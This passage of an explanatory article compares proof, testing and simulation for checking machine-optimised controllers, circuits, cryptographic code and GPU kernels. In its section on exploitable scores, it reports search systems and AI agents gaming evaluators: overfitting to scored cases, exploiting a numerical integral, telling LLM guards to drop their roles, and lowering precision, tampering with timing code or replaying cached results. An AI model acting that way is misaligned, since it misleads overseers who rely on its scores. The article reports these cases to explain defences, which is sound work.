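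Inside the ball, they replaced the system with a linear one and bounded the error using the curvature of the true equations. The argument works if the ball's radius is below a threshold, which is 0.83 for the Lorenz system and 0.062 for the magnet. However, they estimated the curvature as the largest value among many sampled points, so this part is not a proof. The threshold is inversely proportional to the curvature. To invalidate the argument, the true curvature would have to be about eight times the estimate for the Lorenz system, but only one and a half times for the magnet.

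### A quadrotor that passes every simulation

When a system has more variables, researchers sometimes do without the proof. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) trains controllers for systems whose behaviour depends on a changing but measurable quantity. One is a pendulum with two state variables and a motor whose effectiveness varies. Another is a quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, and a disturbance force that pushes it in three directions. The controller and the certificate both take the changing quantity as an input.

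All the counterexamples came from gradient ascent. Training could stop only when fewer than 1 per cent of the states it found still broke the condition. In a final test with a million such states for each system, about 1 per cent did. The search had pushed these states towards failure, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the region the certificate fails in. Simulated runs started from a million points inside the claimed region and a million more from the wider range, and all of them reached the target. But for each system, all the runs used the same pattern of change in the motor or the disturbance.

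The certificate is therefore false, but the controller may be fine. This resembles the system with x² + y², where V rose at a state but the path from that state still settled. A slightly different V might pass a full check, but the simulations can't prove that one exists.

Niloy and colleagues say they did not use a verifier because existing tools do not directly support a "for every" condition as a precondition. The verifier would need one because their region contains the states where V stays below a limit for every possible value of the changing quantity.

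### Neural networks as certificates for hardware

The same loop can prove that a digital circuit keeps doing what it should. For example, a buffer might fill from 0 to 7 packets, one per clock step, then empty to 0 at the same rate and start again. The claim is that it becomes full infinitely often. A certificate for this is a *ranking function*, which here can be the number of steps until the buffer is next full. Just after the buffer has been full, the number is 13, and it falls by one at every step until the buffer is full again. If the buffer ever stopped becoming full, the number would have to fall forever, which is impossible for a whole number that can't go below zero.

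In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train small networks on random runs of a circuit to act as ranking functions. For a buffer like this one, a network with three hidden units computes the count above plus one. They then round the weights so that the network needs only whole-number arithmetic. An SMT solver checks the rounded network, so the rounding can't invalidate the proof. The solver searches for a single clock step in which the rank fails to fall as required, and they add any counterexample it finds to the training data.

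The method was compared with other model checkers on 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with five hours for each task. It completed 180 tasks, while a leading commercial tool completed 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC completed 117 and 57 respectively. Only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample, because the random runs had already covered most unusual situations. Checking took longer than training on 97 per cent of the tasks.

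The method also failed on all ten tasks for a VGA display controller because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved them all. On another design, the competing tools finished in under a second and the neural method took a few minutes.

A language model can also help by simplifying the circuit. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), the model rewrites parts of a design as simpler statements, and an SMT solver checks that each one allows every behavior the original allowed. A proof about the simpler design therefore also holds for the original.

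Neural model checking has the same limitation as the search for V on the range up to 1.5. A circuit that violates its specification has no valid ranking function, so the learner will fail however long it trains. Each counterexample from the solver refutes a proposed ranking function, but it need not be a run in which the circuit violates its specification. The engineer needs a conventional model checker or a simulation to find such a run.

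## How is machine-optimised code proved correct?

Optimised code usually replaces a slower program that people trust, so the claim to prove is that the two are equivalent, as with the two averaging programs. An *equivalence checker* is a program that tries to prove such a claim.

Suppose the slow program tests whether a whole number x is a power of two. It counts the 1s in the binary form of x and answers yes if there is exactly one. An optimiser replaces the count with a single test:

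x & (x − 1) = 0.

The operation & compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 only where both have a 1. In binary, 4 is 100 and 3 is 011. They have no 1 in common, so the answer for 4 is yes. For 6, the two numbers are 110 and 101, which both start with 1, so the answer is no.

An SMT solver can compare the programs by treating each bit as an unknown that is either 0 or 1. If x has three bits, x₂, x₁ and x₀, then x & (x − 1) has these bits:

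- the first is 1 if x₂ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₀ is 1;
- the middle one is 1 if x₁ and x₀ are both 1;
- the last is always 0, because subtracting 1 always changes the last bit.

The fast program therefore returns yes if at most one bit of x is 1, while the slow one returns yes if exactly one bit is 1. These conditions differ only when all three bits are 0, so the solver returns the counterexample x = 0, which the fast program wrongly classifies as a power of two.

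If the optimiser adds a test for x ≠ 0, the solver finds no input on which the two programs differ. If the caller never passes zero, the proof can instead assume x ≠ 0 as a precondition, as in conditional superoptimisation. The same method works for 64-bit numbers, even though there are too many to test one by one. However, wide multiplications, which are common in cryptographic code, are much harder for a general solver.

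### Random search for cryptographic code

Experts have often written the fastest cryptographic routines by hand in assembly language, which specifies the processor's individual instructions. Mistakes in such code can break its security. Fiat Cryptography, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, generates C-like code from a mathematical description, and all the major web browsers use some of its output. Its first versions relied on ordinary C compilers to translate this code into machine instructions, but those compilers could introduce bugs and their output was slower than the best handwritten code.

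*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) replaced that last step with a random search. The search makes a small change to an assembly program, such as reordering instructions, and times the result on the processor that will run it. It keeps the faster version and repeats. Every change is meant to preserve what the program computes, but the code that makes the changes could have bugs. An equivalence checker therefore checks the final version against the original C-like program.

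The checker uses techniques from SMT solvers and from *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. For example, the encryption system Curve25519 does arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so its code often has to multiply by 19. An optimised program might do this with two fast instructions, one that computes x + 8x and one that adds twice the result to x. Symbolic execution gives x + 2(x + 8x), which simplifies to 19x and so matches the original multiplication. The two also agree in 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around, because wrapping around preserves such identities.

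No program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so the researchers designed the search and the checker together so that the checker should accept every correct program the search produces. They also proved in Rocq that the checker is sound. The final theorem's statement contains little beyond the mathematical program and a description of what the processor's instructions do, so nobody has to trust the search or a C compiler.

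Kuepper and colleagues report that the resulting code is significantly faster than the output of the open-source C compilers GCC and Clang. It set speed records on Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors for the basic arithmetic of Curve25519, which helps secure web connections, and of secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses. The proof covers only what the code computes, so the evidence for its speed comes from measurements.

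### A proposer that nobody has to trust

CryptOpt co-author Adam Chlipala concludes from the project that a program's origin doesn't affect its correctness if a sound checker examines every finished program. A language model could replace CryptOpt's random changes, and its incorrect suggestions would waste time but fail the check. Chlipala suggests using proofs to judge designs in evolutionary search. Proofs can be hard to find but are usually quick to recheck, even for people who distrust whoever found them.

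He cautions that if the specification differs from what people really wanted, they may be worse off than before, because the proof gives them a false sense of security. In cryptography, for instance, two programs can return identical outputs while the running time of one reveals a secret key. Using a trusted program as the specification reduces the risk of such a mismatch only for the outputs.

The argument also depends on the checker accepting enough good designs. CryptOpt's checker does so because the programs it checks are short and use integer arithmetic, which processors perform exactly, except that results too large to fit wrap around. Machine-learning code is harder to check because it is longer and its arithmetic is less exact.

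### Threads that interfere with each other

A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of *threads*, or streams of instructions, at once. A program that runs on a GPU is called a *kernel*. Companies spend so much running the kernels inside large language models that even modest speedups are valuable. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made one such kernel up to 32.5 per cent faster.

A multithreaded program can be wrong even if each thread is correct on its own. A *data race* occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which access happens first.

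Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, by replacing each number x with eˣ and dividing by the total. For the inputs 0 and 0, both shares are 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. On a GPU, each of two threads might write its exponential to shared memory, wait at a *barrier* until the other has done the same, and then add both values. Without the barrier, the first thread may read the second value before it is written. If that location still contains 0, the first thread returns 1/(1 + 0) = 1 instead of 0.5. On a given GPU, the second thread may always finish in time, so tests on that GPU would never reveal the error.

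Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, found races of this sort in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. The tutorial presents seven increasingly fast versions of a kernel that combines a list of numbers into one. The last three leave out barriers on the unstated assumption that the 32 threads in a group, called a warp, move in step. This was true until NVIDIA dropped that behaviour.

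The researchers found another hidden assumption while checking a kernel written by a language model. A kernel in which 64 threads read an array of 48 entries runs without an error. The reads past the end returned zeros on all the GPUs they tried, but nothing guarantees that future GPUs will do the same.

### Four systems for checking kernels

Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, compares an optimised kernel with a reference kernel. It executes both symbolically, running each thread in turn until it reaches a barrier. If two threads conflict between barriers, Volta reports a race. Otherwise, the researchers' theorem guarantees that every other thread order produces the same output formulas, so Volta needs to check only one order. They checked the central lemma with the proof assistant Agda.

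Volta then compares the formulas. The fast softmax in FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, first subtracts the largest input M. For inputs a and b, the two versions of the first share are

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) and eᵃ⁻ᴹ / (eᵃ⁻ᴹ + eᵇ⁻ᴹ).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second by eᴹ gives the first. General solvers have difficulty proving such identities. On three FlashAttention kernels, the SMT solver Z3 returned "unknown", even with the rule eˣeʸ = eˣ⁺ʸ added, while Volta proved each of them in under three minutes. To keep the formulas manageable, Volta requires fixed array sizes and rejects kernels whose branches depend on the data. GPUs divide threads into blocks, and the researchers checked only the first block of each kernel, assuming that the others behave the same way.

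*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) first checks a kernel for safety. A language model adds annotations that specify which thread may use which memory, and the VerCors verifier checks them. Each memory location carries one unit of permission. A thread needs the whole unit to write and any fraction of it to read, so no other thread can use a location while one is writing to it. VerCors proved 74 of 100 kernels free of races and invalid memory accesses. The annotations often fix the number of threads per block, and the guarantee then applies only to that number.

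None of the other 26 kernels was shown to be wrong. In 17 cases, small irrelevant changes to the code or the notes could determine whether the solver succeeded. One correct kernel failed verification when a sum had four terms but passed when it had two. The researchers eventually proved the full version by manually limiting the facts available to the solver.

Chatterjee and colleagues also proved 14 of the 74 safe kernels equivalent to programs in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. All 14 are simple kernels in which each thread computes one output. A language model translated the mathematical specification into conditions for VerCors, and the researchers checked this translation by hand.

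Their paper also describes a race that tests missed in a kernel written by GPT-4.1. Each thread handles four entries of a list, and if the list's length is not a multiple of 4, the first threads of several blocks may write to the same leftover entries. In the published code, however, this can happen only if each block has one or two threads. Kernels normally have at least 128 threads per block, so a precondition requiring at least three would remove the race without excluding any normal use.

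In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole equivalence proof in Lean. They described the GPU and its instructions in Lean and checked the description of the instructions against real hardware on random inputs. For each kernel, LARK requires a proof that there are no races. A language model then divides the kernel into segments, proves that the division preserves the kernel's meaning, and proves that the segments together compute the PyTorch function.

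The researchers also made 42 faulty kernels by changing one detail at a time, and LARK rejected all of them. Its proofs take a lot of computation. With the model GLM 5.3, a successful proof for a kernel in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language, took about 315 million input tokens on average.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) combined the two approaches, using Lean to prove equivalence and VerCors to prove safety. Its Lean proofs cover 32-bit floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that many kernels use. An ordinary program, not a language model, translates each kernel into Lean as a sequence of steps without parallel threads.

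| System | What it proves | Main assumptions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Same output as a reference kernel, no races | Exact real numbers; fixed sizes; all blocks behave like the first | 26 comparisons proved, three of them between a kernel and itself |
| ProofWright | No races or invalid memory accesses; sometimes also equivalence to PyTorch | Whole numbers or exact real numbers for equivalence; correct translation of the specification | Of 100 kernels, 74 safe and 14 also equivalent |
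| LARK | Equivalence to PyTorch, no races | Exact numbers; accurate model of the GPU; unlimited memory | 10 of 12 basic PTX kernels, all 5 more complex ones and 9 of 10 from open-source projects |
| Browne and colleagues | Equivalence to PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic; no races or invalid memory accesses | Correct translation into sequential steps; functions such as eˣ agree on both sides | Of 30 problems, all 30 equivalent, 23 safe and 22 both |

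The last row gives the results with Claude Opus 5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the numbers were 18, 23 and 11. The four projects used different kernels, models and budgets, so the table does not rank them. LARK assumes unlimited memory, so unlike VerCors, it does not rule out writing past the end of an array.

### Why exact arithmetic is load-bearing

A floating-point number has a limited number of digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

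(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both are 1. Fast kernels divide long sums among many threads, which changes the order of the additions. The claim that such a kernel returns the same output as the slow one is therefore true only in exact arithmetic, not in the arithmetic the machine uses. Exact arithmetic is an assumption the claim depends on, like the motor's limit of g < 1.4.

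The slow and fast versions of softmax are equivalent over the real numbers, but they can give very different results on a computer. For the inputs 100 and 0, the slow version has to compute e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the 32-bit format. The computer stores it as infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). The fast version first subtracts 100 from both inputs and returns 1 for the first share, which is correct to the available precision. The optimisation removes the error in this case, but the same proof would also accept a change that introduced it.

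Driscoll and colleagues chose real numbers deliberately. They note that optimised kernels almost never match the original bit for bit, so a checker that modelled rounding would probably reject many good ones. They also argue that a proven worst-case limit on the difference would be too large to be informative for reordered sums, because artificial inputs can make the error huge. LARK leaves rounding to tests on a GPU.

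Browne and colleagues accept the stricter standard, and it exposed three differences that exact arithmetic hides:

- **Negative zero.** A kernel by Claude Opus 5 had to replace negative numbers by zero. Floating-point arithmetic has both +0 and −0, and the kernel returned −0 where PyTorch's function returns +0. This matters if later code divides by the result, since 1/+0 is infinity and 1/−0 is minus infinity.
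- **A faster exponential.** GPT-5.6 Terra used a quick approximation of eˣ instead of the standard function. LARK, by contrast, treats approximate instructions as exact.
- **A missing NaN.** In a softmax kernel, GPT-5.6 Terra found the largest input with a function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference function passes it on.

The models corrected the first two after the checker rejected them, but GPT-5.6 Terra repeated the third in all five attempts. The third may not affect the final output, because if a row contains a NaN, its total is NaN too, and so is every share, whichever maximum the kernel uses. The Lean proof couldn't use this fact because it treats eˣ as an unknown function.

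Browne and colleagues say that ordinary tests and proofs over the real numbers both miss such differences. The proofs clearly do, because the real numbers have only one zero and no NaN. Whether tests miss them depends on the inputs, and the paper reports no test results for these kernels. Tests are unlikely to include a negative zero by chance, though someone could add one deliberately.

Browne and colleagues, who were not trying to produce fast kernels, use the stricter standard. Their specification for matrix multiplication includes the order of the additions, so a kernel that divides the sum among threads would not meet it. None of the four systems yet proves a useful limit on the rounding error of a kernel that reorders its sums.

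### A race in a published kernel

LARK rejected only one of the ten kernels from open-source projects, a softmax kernel from llm.c, a program for training language models. The kernel goes through each row of numbers three times, to find the maximum, add up the exponentials and write the results. In the last pass, a thread whose position lies beyond the end of the row instead reads the row's last output, which another thread may be writing at the same moment.

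LARK's automatic step could not handle this address, so LARK passed the task to GLM 5.3. Instead of a proof, GLM 5.3 found a counterexample in which thread 0 reads location 50,256 while thread 80 writes to it. The search cost about a tenth as much as a full proof of the kernel would have.

The kernel then discards the value it has read, so the race changes no result at the sizes tested, and no test of the outputs could detect it. Zhang and colleagues call the race benign, but LARK rejects it because LARK's condition concerns only which locations the threads use. When the researchers changed the kernel to read only locations within the row, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the proof.

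The other nine proofs are about changed versions of the kernels, so they do not apply exactly to the published code. The researchers had to adapt every kernel, and in eight of these nine they also changed its meaning slightly, for example by replacing 64-bit positions with 32-bit ones. They list each change.

### The circuit that AlphaEvolve changed

Equivalence checking also applies to hardware, where mistakes are harder to correct after manufacture. AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from an already highly optimised circuit in Google's hardware for multiplying matrices. It wrote the change in Verilog, a standard language for chip design, and Google included the change in a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its own chip for AI. In its May 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind said that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly.

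The announcement doesn't name the methods, which could include a formal equivalence proof, simulation on many inputs, or both. It also doesn't explain why the bits were unnecessary, and the assumptions a proof needs would depend on that reason. Suppose a circuit adds two four-bit numbers. The sum can be as large as 15 + 15 = 30, so the result needs five bits. If the rest of the chip never supplies a number above 7, the sum is at most 14 and the fifth bit is always 0. A checker that examined only the adder would reject removing that bit, with 8 + 8 = 16 as a counterexample. It would accept the change if given the precondition that both inputs are at most 7.

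Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit design that is now part of the next generation of TPUs, but does not describe how engineers checked the design.

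## How does proof compare with testing and simulation?

For the motor with gain k = 1, a proof shows that the error shrinks at every strength from 0.5 to 1.5, provided the motor follows the formula x(1 − kg). A test shows only that the error shrank on one real motor on one occasion, but it includes friction, delay and anything else the formula leaves out. A simulation runs a mathematical model one case at a time. This is much easier than reasoning about all cases, so a simulator can use a far more detailed model than a prover can.

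### What a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose a design fails in a fraction p of cases, and the tests are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n tests without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 300 tests the limit is about 1 per cent, and 95 per cent confidence means that a design with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time.

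Aviation engineers often aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

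They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each failed in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the independence is an assumption, and measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

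A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time on each of a thousand machines could cover three billion hours in 125 days. But the resulting limit would apply to the simulated system, and nobody could confirm by measurement that the simulator handles one-in-a-billion events correctly.

### How a search weakens the evidence

The rule of three applies to a design that someone chose before seeing the test results, but an optimiser chooses afterwards. Suppose it produces 10,000 candidates, each of which fails in 1 per cent of cases, and runs them all on 300 tests. Each candidate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, chance of passing every test, so about 490 pass by luck. The optimiser returns one of these, which still fails in 1 per cent of cases, like every other candidate.

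Worse designs can also pass testing. If all 10,000 candidates failed in 3 per cent of cases, about one would pass all 300 tests. Anyone who saw only that candidate and its results would put its failure rate below 1 per cent.

One correction allows for the number of candidates. To keep the chance of accepting any bad candidate below 5 per cent, the chance for each of the 10,000 must be at most 0.05/10,000. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 3/n to about 12.2/n, so 300 passed tests show only that the rate is below about 4 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 1,215 tests. That number is practical, but the calculation assumes that the candidates existed before the tests. In an evolutionary search, later candidates are altered copies of earlier ones that scored well, so the tests influence the designs themselves as well as which one is chosen.

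Tests that played no part in the search avoid this problem. Only about 24 of the 490 lucky candidates would pass another 300 tests, and the rule of three applies again if the designer chooses a single candidate before running them. If that candidate fails and the designer searches again, the next one needs new tests, since reused tests gradually become part of the search objective.

A sound checker rejects every false claim, no matter how many attempts a search makes, so it needs no such correction. A bad design can still pass if the checker has a bug or is given the wrong claim to check.

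### Scores that a search can exploit

Some candidates pass a finite set of tests because they fit those tests too closely. Georgiev and colleagues saw this with a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. They asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n, but scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all of those values, but when the researchers ran one of the programs on other values of n, it was optimal for only some.

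In another problem, the evaluator estimated an integral numerically and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that earned an impossibly high score. This can happen, for example, if a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A curve with a narrow spike at each point and zero elsewhere would have a large estimated area but almost no real area. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, which worked on related problems. The area under a step function is a finite sum, so the evaluator can compute it exactly instead of estimating it from sample points.

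Elsewhere they made the evaluator more rigorous. For one problem they compared a fast check in rounded arithmetic with a slower one in exact fractions. For another they looked for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Their program moved the object in very small steps and counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84. Sampling puts the volumes of the two best earlier designs at about 1.74 and 1.77.

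An evaluator that contains a language model is particularly easy to exploit. In one experiment, cheap models played the guards in a logic puzzle with a prize of up to $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misapplied their own rules. The search then found questions that told the guards to drop their roles and tell the truth, which earned the full $110. In a similar game, the search found a way to make a model reveal the answer, so the researchers limited that model's replies to yes or no.

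Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report the same behaviour on a larger scale in *SOL-ExecBench*. Their benchmark, from NVIDIA, consists of 235 GPU kernels to speed up. When they ran AI agents on it, they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent, for gaming the evaluator, and they may have missed others. The most common trick, with 259 cases, was to calculate with less precision than the problem required. Other submissions interfered with the timing code, did work where the timer would not count it, or saved a result from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

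They responded with several changes:

- The evaluator checks correctness repeatedly on random inputs and with tighter tolerances.
- Each timed run gets fresh copies of its inputs, so saved results are harder to reuse.
- The evaluator confirms that nobody has altered the timing code, and a language model inspects each submission.
- A person reviews any solution before it becomes a new baseline.

The researchers also dropped problems whose descriptions left loopholes. Some of the defences restrict honest work too. For example, the evaluator forbids kernels from running several streams of GPU work at once, although this can legitimately save time.

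Another safeguard is to calculate a minimum running time that applies to any possible kernel. The GPU can move at most 8 terabytes of data per second, so a kernel that has to move 8 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond. If a submission appears to run faster than its minimum, the researchers review both the submission and the minimum, because the minimum depends only on the sizes of the arrays. A kernel may legitimately beat it if the data contain repetition or other structure that saves work.

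### Fourteen planted bugs

Sadalski and colleagues compared a proof and a benchmark on the same faults. They took five of their verified cache-eviction algorithms and wrote 14 faulty variants, each with one realistic bug. The bugs included keeping one stored item too many, reversing a ranking, and skipping a layer of the model. They also made five controls by editing only comments or rewriting code without changing what it does. They checked each version against the original algorithm's Lean proof. Lean rejected all 14 faulty variants and accepted all five controls.

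The benchmark did much worse. The researchers ran every faulty variant with two language models at two levels of compression, for a total of 56 runs of 200 questions each. In 26 of these runs, the faulty variant scored at least as well as the original, so the benchmark missed the bug even under the most generous rule, which counted any drop in score as a detection.

Some of the bugs were too small to affect the answers. A text of about 4,000 tokens leaves roughly 250 items after sixteenfold compression, so one extra item makes little difference. Other bugs raised the score by breaking the memory limit. A variant that never discards anything leaves more items for the language model to use, and the benchmark scored only the answers.

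A simple test that counted the stored items would have caught both bugs, so the 26 missed runs are evidence against relying on an end-to-end score, not against testing in general.

Lean's perfect record also needs a qualification, because none of the controls changed the program's behaviour. A proof tied to the original code rejects any change in behaviour, even a harmless or useful one. RestoreKV's proof, for example, would presumably reject the researchers' own higher-scoring version along with the bugs. Unlike the benchmark, which measures how well the language model answers, the proof checks whether the code still does what it did before. A looser specification, such as "never store more than m items", would accept both versions and still reject the variant that stores everything.

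### What simulation adds

A study by NASA researchers and colleagues shows how much a proof may have to leave out. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) applied formal verification to the guidance and control software of the Transport Class Model, which simulates a twin-engine airliner. The model includes sensor noise, delays, engines, landing gear and nonlinear aerodynamics. It has about 5,700 blocks, the units of a graphical programming language, and several thousand lines of conventional code. The team derived 20 properties from 88 requirements, but could not formalise three of the properties because they concerned parts, such as spoilers, that the model did not contain.

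One property was that the guidance system can make the aircraft climb at a chosen rate. The team had no formal description of the aircraft's physics, so they restated this property as a claim that the controller commands the aircraft to pitch up whenever it is climbing too slowly. They assumed that the aircraft would then climb faster, which experts confirmed but nobody proved. Most of the other properties also needed assumptions about the physics.

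The simulator can calculate whether the aircraft climbs. Its original developers tested it by comparing its behaviour with an experimental aircraft's. A proof about the model cannot replace this comparison, because the proof does not test whether the model matches a real aircraft.

Simulation can also estimate how often a design fails. If 20 out of 10,000 simulated landings fail, the failure rate is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, assuming the simulated landings resemble real ones. A proof that some landings can fail gives no rate, and in many systems no controller can prevent every failure.

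Tests and simulations can reveal that an assumption is wrong, too. When the ACAS X developers ran counterexamples through the full system, for instance, later advisories resolved many of them. Something similar happened in pure mathematics when Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to check a belief of their own. It concerned polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and their critical points, where the slope is zero. For polynomials of degree 5, they wanted the smallest constant c such that

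(sum of the fourth powers of the critical points) ≤ c × (sum of the fourth powers of the roots),

using absolute values if the numbers are complex. They believed the answer was 0.6, and asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that ruled out everything smaller. It could rule out only values below about 0.543. A polynomial with roots 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, for example, has critical points 2, 2, −1 and −3, which gives 114/210 = 0.543.

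The researchers then found their mistake. The inequality behind 0.6 is exact only if all the roots have the same size, and five real numbers of the same nonzero size cannot add up to zero. They conjectured a new constant for every odd degree above 4, and another mathematician later proved the conjecture. The search had shown that the belief was false, but a proof was needed to show that no polynomial does worse than the new constant.

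Simulators contain assumptions too. Some researchers test robots with *world models*, neural networks that generate a video of what would happen if the robot acted in a certain way. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, explains that a generated run is useful for testing only if it ends in the same success or failure as the real one would. If a world model shows a cup landing upright when the real robot would have dropped it, the robot looks better than it is.

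### Searching for failures

Random simulation is inefficient when failures are rare. Suppose an intruding aircraft makes an abrupt manoeuvre with probability 0.1 at each step, and a near collision requires that manoeuvre at six particular steps in a row. The probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so a random simulation would need about a million encounters to produce one near collision.

*Adaptive stress testing* lets a search program choose the disturbances. The program receives a reward for bringing the aircraft closer together and a penalty for each choice, equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. The penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, for an abrupt manoeuvre and −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, for an uneventful step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the near collision with the lowest total penalty is also the most likely one. The program receives some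 reward for every manoeuvre that narrows the gap, so it can build up the sequence gradually instead of having to find all six manoeuvres at once. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and used it on simulated encounters with ACAS X.

The search finds failures but does not estimate how common they are, because it makes them more frequent. A related method called *importance sampling* corrects for this. If the simulator raises the probability of an abrupt manoeuvre from 0.1 to 0.5 at each of the six steps, one run in 64 ends in a near collision. Each of these near collisions is (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 times as likely in reality as in the altered simulation, so it counts as 0.000064 of a near collision. Multiplying 1/64 by 0.000064 again gives one in a million. About 100 near collisions would occur in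 6,400 runs, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. An ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs to produce as many.

Neither method can show that there are no other failures. Importance sampling may miss a kind of failure that the altered simulator rarely produces. Adaptive stress testing needs near misses to guide it, and a sudden fault may produce few of them. One such fault is the ACAS Xu prototype's change of advice when an angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

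### Testing against an older version

*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. *AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to speed up GPU kernels available only as compiled machine code. There was no written specification, so the original kernel was the only definition of correct behaviour.

A language model edits a kernel's machine code, and the system runs the original and edited kernels and compares their results. For simple kernels, it generates inputs of various shapes and sizes, and places known values around each array to detect writes outside it. For more complicated kernels, it records a real call, including the contents of memory, and replays it. Whole-number results must match exactly, while floating-point results may differ by up to 0.001 but must be almost perfectly correlated overall. The system measures an edited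 kernel's speed only after the kernel passes these tests.

In 12 hours per kernel, AsmEvo found faster versions of 29 of the 30 benchmark kernels. The average speed-up across all 30 was 1.35 times. It also sped up all eight production kernels, though mostly by less. The search made about 138 attempts per benchmark kernel and accepted 5.1 per cent of them. Many rejected candidates may have been correct, because a candidate also had to be measurably faster than the best one so far to be accepted.

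Liu and colleagues' system rejects candidates that fail its correctness tests before timing them, which is why they call the search signal "non-hackable", but the tests catch only errors that appear on the tested inputs. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence of equivalence is empirical and limited to the inputs and settings they tried. With 138 attempts per kernel, some selection effect is also likely. Comparing outputs also could not find a race like the one in llm.c, because that race changes no result.

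LARK found that race, but it needs a PyTorch reference program, whereas differential testing needs only the old kernel. Differential testing also tolerates small rounding differences, so it can accept a kernel that adds numbers in a different order.

### Cost, scale and coverage

| Method | Cases covered | What it can handle | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every case the assumptions allow | Usually single components or simplified models | Often high: Brat and colleagues needed several person-months for their study |
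| Random testing | The cases tried, with a statistical limit for similar cases | Anything that runs | About 3/p tests to show a failure rate below p |
| Simulation | The situations simulated | Whole systems, including their physics | Cheap runs, but someone has to build the simulator and compare it with reality |
| Guided search for failures | The cases tried, with no limit for the rest | Simulators that can measure how close a run came to failure | Far fewer runs than random simulation when failures are rare |
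| Differential testing | The inputs tried, relative to an older version | Any program with a trusted predecessor, even without source code | Low per test: Liu and colleagues fitted about 138 attempts into 12 hours |

Wan and colleagues see a similar trade-off in about 150 methods for judging robots. The less effort a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it comes, the weaker it usually is as evidence of whether the robot did the task. Formal checks can give strong guarantees even though a computer can easily repeat them, but the guarantees hold only if the estimated positions of the robot and the objects around it are right and the robot moves as the model assumes.

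It makes sense to test first, because a few quick tests can eliminate most bad candidates before a prover spends hours on the rest. Numerical results can also lead directly to a proof if a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists when the error is small enough. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for arrangements of equal spheres that all touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Rounding made the computed spheres overlap slightly, but the total overlap was small enough for a theorem to guarantee that an exact arrangement exists.

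### Proving the claim and testing the assumptions

The most useful way to combine proof and testing is to prove a claim under stated assumptions and then test the assumptions. With the tuned gain of k = 10/7, for example, the motor's error provably shrinks whenever g is at least 0.5 and below 1.4. The proof covers every error, so engineers only need to test whether the motors' g stays in that range.

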